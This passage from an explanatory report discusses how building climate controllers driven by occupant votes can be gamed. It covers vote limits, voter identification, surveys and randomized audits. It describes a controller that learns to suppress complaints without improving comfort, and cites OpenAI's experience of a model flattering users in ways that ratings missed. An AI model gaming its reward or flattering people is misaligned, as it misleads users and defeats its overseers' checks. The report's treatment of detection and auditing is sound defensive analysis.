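The simplest defence is to limit how much any one vote can affect the result. In the office with three people, the third person can gain 2.3 °C by exaggerating, but only 0.3 °C if the controller accepts only answers between 20 and 26 °C. The Singapore controller's limits on its comfort target work in a similar way, and they have been used in an occupied building. But Sreenivasan and colleagues did not compare the system with and without these limits, so the effect on strategic voting is unknown. Such limits also restrict people who genuinely need a warmer or cooler room.

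Rate limits stop a burst of presses from counting many times, but people can still gain influence by voting steadily. With a tally every 18 minutes, someone in the Singapore building could take part in 40 tallies during a 12-hour day. Counting only one current preference per person would remove the advantage of voting often, but the system would have to identify voters. The lighting experiment identified them with passwords and location checks, and Lam and colleagues' participants were not especially worried about a system storing their preferences. Neither study measured whether identification made votes more honest.

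None of these limits prevents a controller from wearing people down. To guard against that, the building's owner needs a measure of comfort that the controller can't influence and that isn't part of its reward. The owner could ask a large enough random sample of occupants how they feel. Suppose complaints have fallen by half, and the owner wants to know whether the share of uncomfortable people has also fallen, from 30% to 15%. With 50 answers before and 50 after, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so a real improvement of 15 points could be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 answers each time, it is about 6 points, which is usually enough. The monthly surveys in the Danish office were a measure of this kind, but no controller was acting on the votes there.

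To audit the controller further, the owner could replace it with a fixed setpoint on randomly chosen days and survey people on both kinds of day. If people complain less on the controller's days but report just as much discomfort, the controller has probably learned to avoid complaints without improving comfort. One day without the controller wouldn't undo gradual changes in what people want or in their willingness to complain, so to detect those changes the owner would need to leave some similar rooms on the fixed setpoint for months.

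OpenAI's experience is the best evidence here that independent checks can detect this kind of problem, since expert testers noticed something that didn't show up in the user ratings. It also shows that a check is useless if nobody acts on it. The company has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user data look good. A building operator would need a similar rule, decided in advance, for what to do when the survey and the complaint count conflict.
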